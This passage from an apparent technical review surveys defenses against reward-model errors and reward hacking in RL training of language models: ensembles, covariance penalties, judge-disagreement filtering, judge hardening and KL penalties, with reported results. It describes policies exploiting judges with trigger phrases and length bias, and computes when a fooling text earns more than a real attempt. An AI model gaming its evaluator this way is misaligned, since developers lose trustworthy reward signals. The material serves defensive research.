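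A single pair of error rates for all prompts also hides where the verifier is guessing. If J is 0.8 on 90% of prompts and zero on the rest, the overall J is 0.72, and the correction multiplies every advantage by 1.39, including those that are pure noise. Separate rates would show where J is zero, but the right response is to give those prompts no weight.

Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction that remains stable under heavier noise. It needs only the false-negative rate, which a small language model estimates by rechecking some rejected answers. In Gupta and Joshi's test where the verifier's rejections depended on format, the score was 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over an ordinary rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the reference answers were copied from the policy's own mistakes, even with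 the true error rates.

Sampling more responses is a cruder way to average out noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small Qwen2.5 models with injected errors, and the accuracy gap persisted even with many more responses per prompt. Changing the verdicts is more direct. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a small verifier that checks rejected answers a second time. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

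### Penalizing scores that reward models disagree on

The correction treats errors as random, but an ordinary reward model makes the same mistakes every time. A second reward model may make different ones. One way to use this is to train several and score each response by

average score − k · spread of the scores

where k sets how cautious the score is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, credit two papers from 2023 with showing that such ensembles reduce exploitation: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste and colleagues, and *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues. The subtitle of the second adds that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

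The earlier example with wide noise shows why averaging helps. There, 10% of responses had meaningless scores with a standard deviation of 2, and strict selection chose almost nothing else. Averaging four reward models with independent errors halves that standard deviation to 1, the same as for the well-judged responses, so selection no longer favors the noisy ones. With 16 models it falls to 0.5, and selection filters the noisy responses out. But if the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation never falls below 1.41, however many models the developer adds, and strict enough selection will still choose almost only noisy responses.

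Subtracting the spread helps more when the reward models disagree about only some of the responses to a prompt. If they disagree equally about every answer to a tax question, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount, and the group baseline cancels it. For such prompts, a developer has to discard the scores or reduce their weight.

Miao and colleagues detect unreliable scores with a single reward model. They describe each response by a list of numbers h taken from inside the reward model, and measure how unusual it is with the squared Mahalanobis distance

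D² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

where m is the average and S the covariance matrix for responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on combinations of features. If long answers usually have many headings, a long answer with many headings is close to the average, while a short one with many headings is far from it.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers on this measure, and normal responses from the trained policy weren't. Miao and colleagues penalize the distance during training and prove that, in this internal space, the penalty is equivalent to optimizing a pessimistic reward. They also use the distance to detect exploitation. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, about 1% of ordinary responses cross a threshold set at the 1% level,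 so a much larger share suggests exploitation. The penalty can't catch exploits that look ordinary, and it discourages good answers that are unusual.

### Dropping responses that judges disagree on

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, discard uncertain scores instead of lowering them. Two language models rate each response against a rubric. If their ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the method replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The response then has zero advantage and no effect on the update.

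Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 100 steps without a KL penalty and tested on HealthBench. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 led to a score of 30.7%, below the 33.8% from DeepSeek alone. Filtering out the 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most raised the score to 34.7%. The best result, 36.4%, came from using the filter with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and giving more weight to whichever judge was more confident. Without the filter, that combination scored 33.0%.

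These gains are less certain than they look. On a smaller test set, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4% with no filter, 27.3% with 2% of responses dropped, 33.0% with 5% and 25.1% with 14%. There is no obvious reason for dropping 2% to hurt and dropping 5% to help, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and the second judge only filtered responses, the score rose by just 0.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best combination beat the best single judge by 0.6 points over five seeds, which is not statistically significant.

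In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as judges, the filter mostly removed responses that one lenient judge, GPT-4o-mini, had overrated. It removed about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One response argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter would also remove a response in which only one judge had noticed a dangerous mistake.

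### Why a shared stylistic bias gets through

Suppose several reward models all add the same small bonus for length. The bonus raises their average score but not the spread between their scores, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't reduce it, and a filter on disagreement keeps the longer responses. The covariance-based penalty doesn't correct it either if the longer responses stay within the usual range, because covariance measures how familiar a response is. A reward model can be confidently wrong about familiar responses if its training labels were biased.

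An ensemble can even strengthen the bias toward longer answers where the reward models can't judge content. Suppose each model adds 0.1 points for an answer one standard deviation longer than average and makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four models halves the standard deviation of the errors but leaves the bonus at 0.1. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is now about half as large, so it pushes toward longer answers almost twice as hard.

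Judges from different developers seem to share this bias. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policy's responses averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after it, depending on which of four judges was used. Training with the judge that led to the longest responses raised the share that reached the cutoff of about 4,000 characters from 4% to 97%.

A direct penalty on length worked much better. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it reduced the average length from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 29.6% to 31.4%. But developers can penalize only the cues somebody has identified.

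### Refreshing the reward model

If the reward model fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, a developer can retrain it on responses like the current ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without new labels. They retrain on the original pairs but give each pair the weight

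w = [π_now(winner) · π_now(loser)] / [π_old(winner) · π_old(loser)]

where π_old is the policy that wrote the pairs and π_now is the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each response, the pair counts nine times as much.

They trained a one-billion-parameter policy to summarize texts, using a large reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had. Averaged over three seeds, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

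Most of this gain probably didn't come from the weights. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To reduce variance, they had also raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become 1,000 times as likely counted at most 0.7% more. Retraining may have helped partly by replacing one set of arbitrary errors with another, so that the exploits the policy had already learned would earn less reward.

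Reweighting also can't teach the reward model to judge the policy's new responses if the original pairs contain nothing like them.

Huang and colleagues update part of their reward model at every step, using information from inside the policy. In each group of responses, they treat the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, then train the reward model to separate them further. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between near-tied scores. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or by 2.9 to 6.1 when the evaluation controlled for length. But the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so where it is guessing, this training could make it confident in an arbitrary preference.

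### Choosing which responses to label

New labels from a reliable source do add information, but they are expensive. Choosing the responses that the reward model is least sure about can waste them on responses the policy will never write. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, prove a bound for algorithms that learn from a fixed record of past behavior. Only one part of the bound depends on the labels, namely the reward model's uncertainty in the situations that the best policy would visit. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so they rank candidates by

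priority = reachability · u² / (1 + u²)

where u is the uncertainty, and reachability measures how readily a situation leads to others that currently look valuable.

The table shows the share of situations that needed labels before the learned policy reached 95% of the performance possible with every label.

| Task | Both factors | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
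| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

Nobody has tested this rule on language models. Applying it there would mean labeling responses that the reward model is unsure about and that training is likely to make more common. Like the covariance-based penalty, the rule does not catch mistakes the reward model is confident about. Annotators who favor long answers would also add that bias to the new labels.

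### Hardening a judge

When a policy finds a phrase that fools its judge, the developer can train the judge to reject it. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu did this in *AdvJudge-Zero*, using trigger texts they found by searching the judge's likely outputs. In ten later training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed on the two datasets collapsed again.

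A new search still found texts that the hardened judges accepted 8.75 to 31% of the time. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, a text with a 31% acceptance rate gets more reward on average than a real attempt whenever the policy solves fewer than about 26% of its problems. A hardened judge may therefore still be exploitable on hard problems even if it is safe on easy ones.

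Zhao and colleagues trained a judge in advance to reject the openings of solutions cut off before the answer. The judge then accepted the contentless phrases they tested only 0.1% of the time, but they didn't train a policy against it. A developer with a trusted but expensive verifier can alternate it with the flawed one, although Egashira and colleagues had to use theirs on every second step to prevent collapse.

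### What a KL penalty can do

A KL penalty works best against drift, where the scores don't push the policy steadily in any direction. Against a consistent error, its effect depends on how much the policy gains and how much it has to change. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its responses with a certain word. A policy that always opens with that word, and otherwise stays the same, has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. With β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.12 points, so the policy comes out ahead if the reward model's bonus for the word is any larger. Exploiting rare responses with enormous scores can incur an even smaller penalty.

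Measuring the penalty from the current policy, as Ackermann and colleagues do after each retraining, weakens this protection where the reward model is guessing. With β = 0.5, a response with an undeserved lead of one point would gain a factor of 7.4 in each full round, or about 400 after three rounds.

A developer who knows on which prompts the reward model is unreliable can use a larger penalty coefficient β on those prompts alone. The best policy depends only on the ratio of score to β, so multiplying β by ten on tax questions has the same effect as dividing their scores by ten. The policy would then stay close to the reference model on tax and still learn freely about cooking, apart from any spillover between the two.

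### Matching remedies to errors

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. In the table, an asterisk marks combinations tested while training a language model. Experiments with ordinary reward models usually mix fixed errors with stylistic cues, and the table lists these experiments under fixed errors.

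| Remedy | Tied scores | Fresh noise | Fixed errors | Stylistic cues | Self-reinforcing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not dividing by the standard deviation | Keeps updates small | No clear benefit* | No help | Weakens small bonuses | No help |
| Correcting for error rates | No help | Helps less as J nears zero* | Failed on copied mistakes* | Helped with rejected formats* | No help |
| Ensemble with a penalty on spread | Shrinks arbitrary gaps | Averages it out | Helps if errors differ* | Misses shared cues | Misses shared triggers |
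| Covariance-based penalty | No help | No help | Catches unusual responses* | Misses ordinary-looking cues | Catches unusual outputs |
| Dropping disputed responses | No help | Removes some | Catches one judge's errors* | Misses shared cues | Misses shared triggers |
| Reweighting old labels | No help | No help | Some help* | Keeps annotators' biases | No help |
| Buying new labels | Reveal real differences | Help | Help | Help if annotators judge content | Prevented collapse when well chosen* |
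| Hardening the judge | No help | No help | Fixes known errors | Fixes known cues | Prevented collapse* |
| Alternating with a trusted verifier | Reveals real differences | Helps | Helps | Reduced or prevented harm* | Should help |
| KL penalty | Limits drift | Limits drift | Acts like stopping early* | Lets cheap cues through | Delays collapse at best* |
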